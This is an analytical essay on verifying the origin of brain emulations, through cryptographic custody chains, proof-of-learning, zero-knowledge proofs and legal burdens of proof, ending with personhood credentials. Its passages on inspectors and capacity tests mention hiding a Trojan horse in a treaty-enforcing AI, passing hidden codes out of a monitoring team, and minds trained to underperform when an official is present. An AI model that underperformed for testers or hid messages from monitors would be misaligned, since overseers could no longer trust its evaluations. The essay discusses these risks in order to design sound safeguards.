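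Copying also makes a match weaker evidence of fraud. If one face appears on four passport applications, at least three of the names are false, but four applications to a register of minds that contain the same wiring may all come from honest copies of the engineer. The register would have to identify the donor and the individual copy separately, especially under a law that allowed one vote per donor. Custody would also be harder. The police kept Flockton Grey until 1986 and knew where he was, but the owner of a seized emulation could start another copy elsewhere.

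In one way, digital minds would be easier to check than horses. A horse's DNA test compares a dozen or so markers, but a computer can compare two files in full and find a single changed number. A maintained file does not age, so an inspector could check an unused copy against it a century after enrolment.

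## Signed records from brain scan to running mind

Comparing a digital mind with an old file can help verify the mind's origin only if nobody has altered or swapped the file since enrolment. Software companies and camera makers already use cryptography to detect such changes. A scanning company could use the same tools to keep a custody chain, an unbroken record of who held and changed what at each step from the donor's brain to the running mind. Nobody has built one for an emulation, so the version below extrapolates from software and photographs.

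### Five cryptographic tools

A hash is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file of any length. Under SHA-256, a widely used formula, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one connection in the engineer's wiring file would also completely change its hash. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an official who writes down the wiring file's 64-character hash today can use it later to check whether a file is the same one, but not to find out who made it.

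The official needs a digital signature for that. A signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may see. Suppose a notary signs the hash of the engineer's consent form. Anyone with the notary's public key can confirm that the signature was made with the matching private key and that nobody has changed the form since. However, someone who stole the private key could sign as the notary, and the notary could knowingly sign a false document.

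A trusted timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date. The company sends the file's hash to an independent service, which adds the time and signs both. If the service stamped the consent form in March and the engineer died in June, nobody forged the form after her death. But the form could be much older than March. To show that a file is no older than its stated date, its maker can include something unpredictable, such as that day's lottery numbers.

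An append-only log is a list that people can add to but cannot secretly alter. Its keeper hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash summarises the whole list. In a log of 1,048,576 entries, it takes 20 hashes to prove that the engineer's scan is among them, because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes. If the keeper deleted an entry, the summary would stop matching the copies that outsiders had saved. John Drewe could have added a forged catalogue to such a log, but the log would have shown that he added it decades after the exhibition.

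Hardware attestation is a signed report from a chip about what its computer is running. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip. When the consulting firm starts the engineer's program, the chip hashes the program and signs the result together with a random number from the official, so that the firm can't reuse an old report. The official then compares the hash with the one in the register. The method depends on the key staying secret, but researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware, and the owner of a data centre has plenty of time to open the machines and tamper with them.

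### A custody chain for the engineer

Each record in the chain would contain the hash of the record before it:

record = signature on (hash of previous record, hash of input, hash of output, description, time)

If somebody rewrote the imaging record years later, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the reconstruction record. Different people should sign different records, so that a forger has to corrupt several signers.

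| Link | Who signs | What the signatures prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and identification | The engineer, and a notary who checked her identity | The holder of her key agreed to these terms, and the notary vouched for her | Whether she understood the terms, and whose brain the company scanned later |
| Preservation | The doctor who certified her death, and the preservation team | They reported sealing her brain in a numbered container | How well they preserved it, and whether anyone swapped it |
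| Imaging | The scanner, its operator and an outside witness | They vouched for these images | Whether a brain was in the scanner |
| Reconstruction | The company, and each person who corrected the map | Which images, software and corrections they say they used | Whether the map follows from them |
| Fitting | The modellers | Which recordings and settings they say they used | Whether they also used her letters |
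| First run | The computer's attestation chip, and the registrar | A program with the registered hash started on this machine | Whether it is a good copy, and what the firm will run tomorrow |
| Later edits | Whoever makes the edit, and the emulation if the law requires its consent | The file before and after, and the stated reason | Edits that nobody recorded |
| Copies | The registrar | This copy has permission to run | Copies that nobody registered |

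The imaging link strains the tools because it produces so much data. A single computer hashing 10 gigabytes a second would take about 3,200 years to process one zettabyte, the low end of the estimates for a human brain. A hundred thousand computers could do it in 12 days. It would be easier to hash each slice as the microscope photographs it and combine the hashes as a log does. An inspector could then check a single slice without the rest.

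Reconstruction depends partly on human judgement, such as deciding that two fragments belong to the same neuron. An inspector cannot reproduce these decisions by calculation, so the chain of records would have to store every correction as a signed input. A dishonest company could still hide alterations among millions of genuine corrections, so an inspector should compare a random sample of the corrections with the scan images.

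The file keeps changing after the first run. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that developers must hash and sign an AI model again whenever they retrain or compress it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed between such edits, but an emulation's connections would change whenever it learned something, so within moments of waking, the engineer's emulation would no longer match its registered hash.

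The firm could sign a snapshot every night. An inspector could recalculate how Monday's mind became Tuesday's only if the firm also stored everything she saw and heard in between, and she might reasonably refuse to allow that. Without that recording, the signatures show only that the firm claims one snapshot grew out of the other. Comparing the wiring in the two snapshots could support the claim.

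Copies cause a different problem, because an exact copy of a file includes its signatures. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes the same gap in Sigstore, a popular system for signing software. Sigstore checks a publisher's identity, issues a certificate that soon expires, and records the signature in a public log. If the publisher uploads one program to two sites, both copies carry identical signatures, and a user cannot tell which site supplied a given copy. A registrar could give each authorised copy of the engineer a separate key, held in the computer's attestation chip. If the key were stored in the mind's file, anyone who copied the file would also get the key.

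An owner who wanted to hide an emulation would leave its records behind. But the log might still give officials a lead. If it listed 500 scanned brains but only 480 registered emulations or sealed scans, they could ask what happened to the other 20.

### What was in the scanner

The weakest part of the chain is the step from tissue to data. A signature on the images identifies who vouched for them but cannot show that a brain was in the scanner, let alone that it was the engineer's. Every later record depends on those images, so it is subject to the same uncertainty.

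Camera makers face the same difficulty. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed photographs, the closest working system to this chain. A camera attaches signed statements to each picture, such as when it was taken, and editing programs can add their own about what they changed. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, trust depends on the signer's identity. A white paper from C2PA (2025) describes two lists of trusted organisations, one for signers' certificates and one for timestamps. The system checks that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that the signer is on a trusted list. C2PA states that the system does not judge whether a picture's recorded history is true.

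A forger could therefore display a fake picture on a screen, photograph it and get a genuine signature. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to prevent this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional. A photo of an actor dressed as a soldier would still pass, even if it were presented as a photo of a real soldier. Sony warns that its service verifies how a photo was made, not whether claims about what it shows are true.

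Nikon's attempt failed sooner. On 27 August 2025 Nikon (2025) released an update for its Z6III camera with a signing service meant to make images more credible. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture from another camera that had no signing certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he then made it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He converted the picture into Nikon's file format, grafted it onto a file from a second camera, and used the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several exposures in one image. The camera produced an exact digital copy of the AI picture with a valid signature.

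Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, but cameras that already held certificates could go on signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. The common checking tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they continued to accept the pug image. When Horshack turned that check on, his pictures failed. A year later the service was still disabled, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

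A brain scanner could have a similar vulnerability. Imaging a human brain might take months and many microscopes, so the software would need ways to resume after a fault, replace a blurred image and merge files from different machines. An attacker could use any of these functions to import synthetic images and have the scanner sign them.

Withdrawing the scanner's certificates would also hurt honest customers. Nikon told its users that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance. A photographer can take another picture, but the engineer can't be scanned again because the first scan destroyed the brain. Timestamps would help if a thief stole the scanner's key on a known date, because officials could still trust earlier signatures. They would not help with a flaw like Nikon's, which existed from the day the service began.

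An outside witness could make forgery harder with something like Sony's depth check. Before the scan, the witness could put microscopic beads into the preserved brain in a secret pattern. The witness would reveal where the beads were only after the company had published the hash of its images. If the company had invented the images, they would show the beads in the wrong places. This scheme is speculative, and a forger might find the beads with an X-ray or bribe the witness. But together with a DNA test on the same block of tissue, and slices kept for later comparison, it would at least force a forger to deceive or corrupt more people.

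### Proving that the scan produced the mind

Even a perfect record of the scan would not show that the mind came from it, and neither would a signature on the finished product. The Open Source Security Foundation's standard for signing AI models covers the hash of every file in a model's folder. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but that users who download one still have to check the signature by hand. The signature identifies the files and their signer, but does not show how the contents were calculated.

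An inspector could check this directly by running the company's programs on the signed scan and comparing the result's hash with the registered one. However, *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that two correct runs on different hardware often give slightly different numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics chips split long sums in different ways, and a difference in the last digit produces a completely different hash.

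Early methods allowed for this by accepting approximate matches. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers save a model's weights at regular intervals during training and record which data they used. A checker starts from one saved version, repeats the training up to the next and accepts the result if the two are close enough. To save computing, the checker repeats only the intervals in which the weights changed most, where cheating seems most likely. The method aimed to stop a thief from claiming to have trained a stolen model, and the paper argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as honest training.

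Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forging a training record could take much less computation than honest training. A forger can hide false steps inside the allowance for rounding, or arrange the record so that the checker examines only harmless steps. They concluded that nobody could make the method provably secure without a better understanding of how networks learn. Even if the method met its original goal of making forgery as expensive as honest training, that would not be enough for origin claims, because someone trying to win an estate or an election might gladly pay that much.

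Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set the harder goal of catching any forger with realistic resources who lies about the training data. One of their tests relies on a network doing unusually well on material it has just learned. If a saved version does not do unusually well on the data that the developer says came just before it, the record is suspect. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. Choi and colleagues do not claim that their tests are provably robust, and they accept that efficient checks will almost certainly miss changes to a few pieces of data.

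They also address a very simple fraud, where a developer claims that training began with the finished weights. Their remedy is to make the developer commit in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights. This remedy doesn't work for an emulation, because an emulation starts from a scan, not from random numbers. A company could label its finished imitation as the reconstruction, then truthfully record that fitting changed very little.

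By September 2026 it was possible to repeat a small language model's training exactly. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every sum, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the sequence of training text, so that different kinds of chip give identical results. Anyone can repeat any training step on an ordinary computer and compare hashes. The model has 1.6 billion weights and trained for about a month on 48 graphics chips. Making the results exact made training about five times as expensive. Gensyn, the company behind the model, owns the software library that makes the results match, so auditors who use the library also have to trust Gensyn.

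Repeating the whole run on one machine is impractical, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. To verify an origin claim, the volunteers would have to check nearly every step, because a forger needs only one false step to replace the engineer's wiring with an imitation. The run took about 85,000 steps. If volunteers repeated 1,000 of them at random, they would have a 1.2% chance of finding the false one. For a 95% chance, they would have to check more than 80,000. Checking the biggest changes first would catch a crude swap, but a forger could spread the swap over many small changes.

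Repeating the calculation also means giving the inspector the engineer's scan, with whatever memories it holds. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a checker confirm that a calculation gave the claimed result without seeing the private data. The company could prove that a published program turned the scan with one hash into the mind with another hash, without showing anyone the scan.

Proving how a model was trained takes a long time. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls it substantially harder than proving a single run of a finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 85,000 steps would take about 2.4 years, for a network less than a hundredth the size of Open-1B. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning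 for LLMs* (2025) cut the time to about 17 seconds a step by training only a small set of weights, and a laptop can check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds.

Liang and colleagues' own system is much faster because it proves a model's test score, not how the model learned. A developer commits to a model by publishing a code that fixes its weights, an auditor then chooses the test material, and the developer proves the score. By adding up separately timed operations, they estimate 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. They warn against reading the proof as a guarantee of provenance. The order of events would still be useful in an interview, because if the consulting firm had to publish such a code for the mind before the official chose any questions, it could not retrain the mind to suit them.

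Most such proofs also check a rounded version of the calculation. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give what they believe is the first efficient proof system in which both the prover and the checker may round as they go. Let C(x) be the exact result and y the claimed one. The checker always accepts an honest proof if |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀ and almost always rejects a false one if |y − C(x)| > Δ, where Δ₀ is smaller than Δ. The system is still theoretical, and the precision its guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of successive stages in the calculation, which for an emulation would rise with every simulated moment.

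None of these methods would catch a company that hid the imitation in the program. The program could accept the engineer's scan, ignore it and output a network trained on her letters. Anyone who reran the steps would get exactly the same results, and a zero-knowledge proof would be valid. An inspector could test for this by running the same program on somebody else's scan. If the result still talked like the engineer, the resemblance did not come from her scan.

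### Records that outlast their cryptography

An emulation could run for centuries, longer than signature schemes last. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, another AI developer, reporting that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards that the US standards agency NIST has issued to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They did not name the algorithms or say whether the weaknesses affect signatures.

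Anyone who breaks a signature scheme can sign new documents with old keys. If the notary signed the engineer's consent form in 2060, a forger who breaks the scheme in 2100 can produce a second form that permits 10,000 copies, with a 2060 date and the notary's apparently valid signature. According to C2PA, officials can keep checking a signature that has a trusted timestamp indefinitely, but that holds only while the timestamp's own cryptography is sound.

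The remedy is to renew the evidence while the old scheme still works. In 2085, say, the registrar bundles the form with its signature and its first timestamp, hashes the bundle with a newer formula and gets a new timestamp under a stronger scheme. An official in 2150 can reason that the signature already existed in 2085, when nobody could forge it. The forger's version has no stamp from before 2100. If tₖ is the date of the kth timestamp and fₖ is the date when someone first becomes able to break its scheme, the record stays reliable as long as

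tₖ₊₁ < fₖ for every k

Re-signing works similarly, but someone has to sign again. The notary will be dead by 2150 and the scanning company may have closed, so the registrar would have to sign a statement that the old signatures were valid on the day of the check. Future officials would then have to trust the registrar's honesty as well as the mathematics. A new timestamp requires less trust, because anyone can still examine the original signature in the bundle.

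The registrar cannot know fₖ in advance and may not learn it promptly. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public, and they are withholding their methods. Someone else could have made the same discovery earlier and kept it secret. Records renewed after a secret break could include forgeries. Using two schemes based on different mathematics from the start would therefore be safer, since a forger would have to break both. The registrar could also print the log's summary hash in newspapers, since a mathematical discovery would not alter the printed copies.

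Hash formulas also become less secure over time. Once people can find two files with the same hash, a company could prepare a genuine scan and a false one that match, register the first and later produce the second. To prevent this, the registrar must apply a new formula to the complete images before the old formula fails. Hashing the old hash is not enough, because both files would still share it. For a human brain, rehashing the images means storing and rereading a zettabyte or more at every change of formula. If the company has deleted the images to save money, nobody can renew the evidence for them.

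Someone also has to remember to renew the records. Suppose the registrar must renew the engineer's records every 20 years and succeeds 99% of the time. Over 300 years, the chance that all 15 renewals succeed is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%. If two registrars in different countries each kept a full set and failed independently, the chance that at least one set survived would be about 98%.

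## Deciding disputed claims when the evidence is imperfect

Good records will settle some claims quickly, but officials will also have to decide claims from those who have lost their records or never had any. Rejecting a true claim may leave a person as somebody's property, while accepting a false one may give a forger money, votes or legal cover.

### Real emulations among the rejected

Suppose 10,000 minds apply to a register and 9,500 of them are real emulations. The official's test accepts 98% of real emulations and 10% of false claimants. These figures, like the others in this section's calculations, are invented.

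| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emulations | 9,310 | 190 | 9,500 |
| False claimants | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| All claimants | 9,360 | 640 | 10,000 |

The test rejects only 2% of real emulations, but they make up about 30% of the minds it rejects (190 of 640) because they outnumber false claimants by 19 to 1. If owners could delete every rejected mind, they could delete 190 real emulations.

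Forgers can change these proportions, because a program can submit applications at almost no cost. If they submitted 100,000 false claims instead of 500, the same test would admit 10,000 of them, more than the 9,310 real emulations it admits. Real emulations would then be only 0.2% of the rejected, and officials might decide that appeals waste time, although the same 190 real emulations would still need them. An application fee would help, as would a limit on claims under one donor's name.

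An appeal would admit 186 of the 190 if it used a second test that was equally accurate and completely independent of the first. It would also admit 45 more false claimants, nearly doubling their number on the register. But a mind that failed a memory interview because of a scanning error would probably fail another one, so the appeal should use a different kind of evidence, such as stored tissue.

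### When false minds copy themselves

Let R be the harm done by rejecting one real emulation, and A the harm done by giving one false claimant an emulation's rights. In the table, the wrongful rejections do 190R of harm and the wrongful admissions do 50A. The wrongful admissions do more harm only if A is more than 3.8 times R, which is hard to believe if rejection can lead to deletion.

If each admitted false mind makes 1,000 copies that inherit its status, the 50 false minds become 50,050. If every copy could vote, they would outnumber the real emulations on the register by more than five to one. The rejections would then do more harm than the false admissions only if R is more than 263 times A. This counts every copy separately, although Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be another instance of the same person instead of a new one.

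Copying makes a stricter test more attractive. A new test that accepted 95% of real emulations and 1% of false claimants would reject 285 more real emulations and admit 45 fewer false claimants. For each additional real emulation rejected, it would keep out about 0.16 false minds without copying and about 158 with copying.

However, owners can copy rejected emulations too. Once a consulting firm has a ruling that the engineer is ordinary software, it can copy her without asking anyone. If the owners of all 190 rejected emulations made 1,000 copies of each, 190,190 emulations would lack rights, and the break-even point would return to 3.8.

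The official can turn this into a standard of proof. Let p be the probability that a claimant is a real emulation, and N the number of minds that would gain rights if the claim were false. Ignoring copies of rejected emulations, admission does less expected harm than rejection when

p × R > (1 − p) × N × A

If R is nine times A and N is 1, the official should admit any claimant whose claim has a probability above 10% of being true. If N is 1,001, the probability has to exceed 99.1%. A law could keep N at 1 by protecting a newly admitted mind from deletion immediately but forbidding anyone to copy it until the time for challenges had passed. The official could then use the 10% standard.

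### Minds without records

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be, and a burden of proof sets who must supply it, usually the claimant. But if the firm running the engineer's emulation has the only scan record, and would owe her wages if she proved her origin, it has a reason to destroy the record. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that moral personhood should not depend on a burden of proof placed on excluded beings who have no means of meeting it. The argument concerns demands that AI systems prove they are sentient, but it applies equally to a demand for records that someone else has destroyed.

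Governments already decide claims by people without papers. Someone who claims to be stateless has to prove a negative, that no country considers them its national. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, advises in its *Handbook on Protection of Stateless Persons* (2014) that the applicant and the examiner share the burden of proof. The applicant must tell the truth and submit whatever evidence is reasonably available, and the examiner must look for evidence too. UNHCR also recommends that applicants only have to establish statelessness "to a reasonable degree", a lower standard of proof than usual, because a wrongful rejection can do serious harm.

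In *AS (Guinea) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2018), the English Court of Appeal declined to adopt the lower standard. It held that the appellant, a man born in Guinea, had to prove his statelessness on the balance of probabilities, meaning that he was more likely than not to be stateless. He said that he had no identity documents and that the Guinean embassy had no evidence of his nationality. A tribunal had found him "remarkably inactive" because he had not contacted his old college, the birth registry, his mother or his sister.

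The Court of Appeal accepted that refugees need a lower standard of proof, because they have to show what might happen to them in another country, and a mistake can be disastrous. The Refugee Law Reader's *UNHCR Documents* cites a 1989 Australian decision that a "real chance" of persecution can be less than 50%. However, the Court of Appeal reasoned that a stateless person can usually ask an embassy for documents without danger. It also quoted an earlier judgment's warning that, under a low standard, applicants could win by deliberately not asking for them.

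Like a stateless person's claim, a digital mind's claim concerns a fact that records could settle. But asking for the records may be as dangerous for the digital mind as it is for a refugee. If the engineer asks her owner for the scan file, the owner may delete the file or the engineer herself. UNHCR tells officials not to contact a government that an applicant fears will persecute them, unless they have definitively ruled out refugee status and similar protection. An official should likewise seal the owner's computers before revealing that the engineer has made a claim.

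A low standard of proof would help forgers if it let a mind win its claim without taking a tissue test. UNHCR distinguishes applicants who are unable to produce evidence from those who are unwilling, and a register could do the same. It could accept weaker evidence from a mind whose donor left no tissue, but would normally reject the claim of a mind that refused an available test.

Missing records should count against a party that lost them and benefits from the loss. Judges in many countries may already infer that a party destroyed evidence because it was damaging. If the consulting firm loses the engineer's scan record and then calls her ordinary software, an official could presume that she is an emulation until the firm shows otherwise. If a company sells a mind as an emulation and says that a fire destroyed the scan, the official should presume that the mind is not an emulation until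 the company shows that it is. Otherwise a company could gain human status for its products by claiming to have lost scans that never existed.

Some emulations will not know they have a claim, because an owner has erased their memories of being human. UNHCR recommends that officials be able to start a case themselves, and that the state take on more of the burden of proof when the applicant is a child. It also allows governments to recognise a whole group when its members' situation is obvious. A registrar could similarly admit every emulation from one well-audited scanning company. But any imitation among them would also be admitted without an examination, so admission this way should not include permission to make copies.

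### While a claim is pending and after a mistake

UNHCR says a person is stateless from the moment they meet the definition, and that an official decision merely declares it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) similarly treats legal identity as the state's recognition of a fact, not a gift. On this view, the engineer is entitled to protection before anyone has approved her claim, and perhaps to back pay once it is approved.

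UNHCR asks governments not to remove applicants from the country while their claims are pending. For a digital mind, the equivalent would be a ban on deleting, editing or copying it, with an independent body holding a sealed snapshot as evidence. Designed minds facing deletion might then file hopeless claims to gain time. If exact copies had to share one claim, a maker could not protect 10,000 copies by filing a separate claim for each.

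The wait for a decision could feel very long to a digital mind. UNHCR considers it generally undesirable for a first decision on an asylum claim to take more than six months. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expects the typical emulation to run about 1,000 times as fast as a human mind, so it would experience six months as 500 years. The registrar could slow or pause the mind, but should need its consent, because pausing a person against their will would resemble detention, and UNHCR calls routine detention of asylum applicants arbitrary.

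A mind whose claim is rejected needs to be able to appeal to someone other than the company, its owner or the official who first decided the claim. UNHCR wants an independent body to hear asylum appeals on both the facts and the law. Rejection should also be reversible where possible. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving copies of early AI systems so that society can later compensate them for restrictions imposed for public safety. By extension, a registrar could save a rejected mind instead of letting its owner delete it. If better evidence appeared in 20 years, the mind could be run again, although its friends might have died by then.

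Officials may also discover that they accepted a false claim. Suppose an imitation of the engineer has held her patents for five years and sincerely believes it is her. Officials should penalize the maker who implanted the belief, because the imitation did nothing dishonest. The patents should go to the rightful heir.

An imitation that loses the patents need not lose everything else. When a stateless person acquires a nationality, a government may have grounds to cancel their residence permit, but UNHCR asks governments to consider the person's private and family life first. The imitation might have friends, a job and an understandable terror of deletion. It should receive an explanation, a lawyer and enough computing time to arrange its affairs. Nobody should remove its false memories without its consent, since that could destroy the only personality it has. Bostrom and Shulman propose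 letting an earlier saved version of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. This would help less here, because every earlier version may hold the same false belief.

### The inspector who forgets

An inspector who reads a mind's files may see its clients' secrets and its private thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector would protect both by forgetting everything except its verdict. Such an inspector could report whether the engineer's wiring matched a registered scan without revealing anything else about her.

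The idea goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010), which describes how two countries that distrust each other could enforce a treaty. Each country supplies copies of minds it trusts to a joint monitoring team. An open-source program protects the team from tampering, and every member can check what the team sees and hears. The team sends only short, public messages, which leave little room for hidden codes, and each member can independently warn the world of a violation. The team regularly reverts to a saved state, so it cannot pass on secrets that would help someone attack the country it inspected.

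Hanson developed a version for private secrets in a blog post, *Bits Of Secrets*. Suppose you want to persuade a colleague to avoid a party without telling her why. Copies of both of you enter a sealed computer, your copy explains, and her copy decides whether you are right. The computer then erases everything except her copy's yes-or-no answer. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson also imagines short-lived police copies that study private information and report only violations of the law. Bostrom and Shulman cite both writers.

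Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if officials ask enough questions. Twenty well-chosen questions can identify one possibility among 1,048,576 (2²⁰), enough to find a six-digit password. The law should therefore fix the question in advance, such as "Does this wiring match the registered scan?", and limit how often officials can ask it. Hanson points out that the length of the conversation and traces of which files the copies opened could also reveal information. He suggests a standard running time and hidden access to a standard set of sources.

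The inspector must also be honest. Bostrom and Shulman propose making its source code public, but that may not be enough. If the inspector is a trained network or an emulation, the public code might only describe how to run it, while its loyalties depend on billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. They discuss a similar problem with AI systems that enforce treaties, where a skilled builder could hide a "Trojan horse" from a less skilled partner. One remedy is for the less skilled side to build the system and the more skilled side to check it. A registrar could build the inspector and let the scanning company examine it, provided the registrar could build a good one. Another safeguard is Shulman's joint team, to which the registrar, the owner and the claimant's lawyer could each supply a member.

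Even an honest inspector might give in to threats. Hanson recognises that one copy could threaten the other inside the box, and suggests adding an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can declare the result void. An owner could also hide the evidence from the inspector by moving an emulation to another building before the visit. Encryption may not hide a mind while it runs on an ordinary computer. Fully homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stay encrypted, but it is far too slow for an emulation today.

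Forgetting also makes an appeal harder. UNHCR says officials should give written reasons, but an inspector that remembers nothing cannot explain its answer. The registrar could keep an encrypted snapshot of the evidence and let a different inspector examine it on appeal, but some private information would then have to survive the first inspection. The registrar also has to notice when two supposed donors have the same wiring, so the inspector would need to leave a fingerprint of each mind along with its yes-or-no answer.

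Finally, the inspector may be a person. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as forgetting part of their own experience, not as death. Philosophers disagree about similar cases. In a survey Shulman cites, slightly over a third thought that someone whose body was destroyed and exactly rebuilt elsewhere would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. A law protecting emulations from deletion could hardly rely on deleting emulated inspectors without their consent. Returning an inspector to a saved state raises the same question, because it erases everything the inspector has experienced since.

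An inspection is easier to justify when a mind requests it to support its claim to an estate. A search of private computers for hidden emulations affects people who have claimed nothing, so inspectors should face stricter limits on what they can report.

### Rights by capacity, inheritance by origin

A legislature could avoid many of these disputes by protecting minds based on their capacities and having officials check origin only when someone claimed a particular donor's property or identity. *Artificial Persons* supports basing protection on capacities. Following the philosopher John Rawls, it bases moral personhood on a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. We can recognise both in what others do, so a mind could show that it had them without proving that it was conscious. Protection on this basis would fit the ontogeny principle, because an emulation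 and a designed mind with the same capacities would get the same protection.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) proposes giving some AI systems the kind of personhood that humans have. Civil registration would give them a legal identity and basic rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that societies can separate to create new statuses for AI systems. A law could therefore protect the imitation of the engineer from deletion without giving it her patents.

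| Benefit | What officials would check | Reason to fake human origin | Reason to hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from deletion and cruelty | Capacities | Gone | Owners would hide capacities instead of origin |
| Wages and the right to refuse work | Capacities | Gone | Owners would hide capacities instead of origin |
| A donor's estate | Origin and identity | Remains, for one donor at a time | Heirs and emulations with debts may still hide origin |
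| One vote per donor | Origin and identity | Remains, and grows with the number of invented donors | Little |
| A higher price for a "real" engineer | Origin, under consumer law | Remains | Little |

Under this arrangement, the 190 real emulations that failed the origin test in the worked example would lose their donors' property but could still pass the capacity test and keep their freedom. R would be much smaller, so officials could safely demand stronger proof of origin. English law already varies the standard of proof in this way. The Court of Appeal quoted an earlier ruling that nationality needs less proof when it bears on a risk of persecution than when it bears on something else.

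A critic could reply that makers can imitate capacities too. A model trained on human writing can produce a moving speech about justice because people have written many such speeches. This mimicry argument is a serious objection to any test that consists of a short conversation, but it is weaker against a test of what a mind does over several years. A mind that keeps its promises even when that is difficult, changes its plans for good reasons and treats others fairly in unfamiliar situations may actually have the capacities. It could still lack consciousness, so anyone who thinks that rights require consciousness will want other evidence, perhaps including evidence of origin.

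A capacity test also gives owners new ways to cheat. A firm could train its digital engineer to sound confused whenever an official was present, or design minds that were excellent at calculation but fell just short of the legal threshold. Inspectors could compare a mind's test performance with its ordinary work, but they could do little about a mind whose maker had deliberately left out a sense of justice.

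A law that protects minds based on their capacities would need stronger controls on creating them than one based on origin, because a maker could create a million protected minds without even forging a donor. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that extending personhood beyond humans might devalue human persons. Keeping the right to vote separate from these protections would address part of that concern, but somebody would still have to pay for the minds' computing. Legislatures could require makers to set aside the money before creating the minds.

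### Personhood credentials

Websites already need to tell people from programs, and several groups have proposed digital credentials for this. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and Jain, 2024) sets two requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and the holder must appear under a different pseudonym at each service, so that services and issuers cannot link the holder's activities even by working together. The holder uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The credentials rely on AI systems being unable to pass as a human offline or break the best cryptography, as was the case in 2024.

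Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being, and take no position on whether an AI system could be a person morally or legally. Like a chatbot, the engineer's emulation could not get a personhood credential by appearing at an office. If she remembered the password to the credential she held in life, she might be able to keep using it, but so could an imitation that had found the password in her papers.

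| Proposal | What the issuer checks | Could a real emulation qualify? | A remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and colleagues' general design | A human being, partly offline | No | A holder can lend the credential to a program |
| World ID | An iris that is not already enrolled | No, because it has no iris | The same |
| *Clear Human Web* | A state-issued identity in a digital wallet | Only if a state gave it one | The state can revoke the identity |
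| Credential for human origin (an extrapolation) | A mind linked to a donor's tissue | Yes | A false first entry would pass to every copy |

*BioBind* (2026) describes how World ID scans a person's iris with a device called the Orb and checks the scan against those already enrolled. *BioBind* itself focuses on proving that the check, the new database entry and the credential all came from the same scan. A register of emulations would need a similar link. Without one, a company could submit one mind for the tissue test and collect the credential for another.

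*Clear Human Web* (2026) acknowledges that its design excludes people who have no state-issued identity in a wallet or no device to run the wallet. Emulations whose records have disappeared would be in a similar position. If several registrars issued origin credentials, as Adler and colleagues recommend for people, emulations could avoid relying on one gatekeeper. But if five registrars each gave the engineer a credential and did not compare their lists, she could have five votes.

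A credential for human origin could protect privacy better than an ordinary scan record. The engineer could prove to a landlord that she descended from a registered donor without revealing whose brain it was. If all 200 of her copies used the same credential, they would share one pseudonym at the election office, which would let the office enforce one vote per donor. At work, an employer could not use the shared pseudonym to tell a reliable copy from one it had dismissed, so each copy would also need its own credential.

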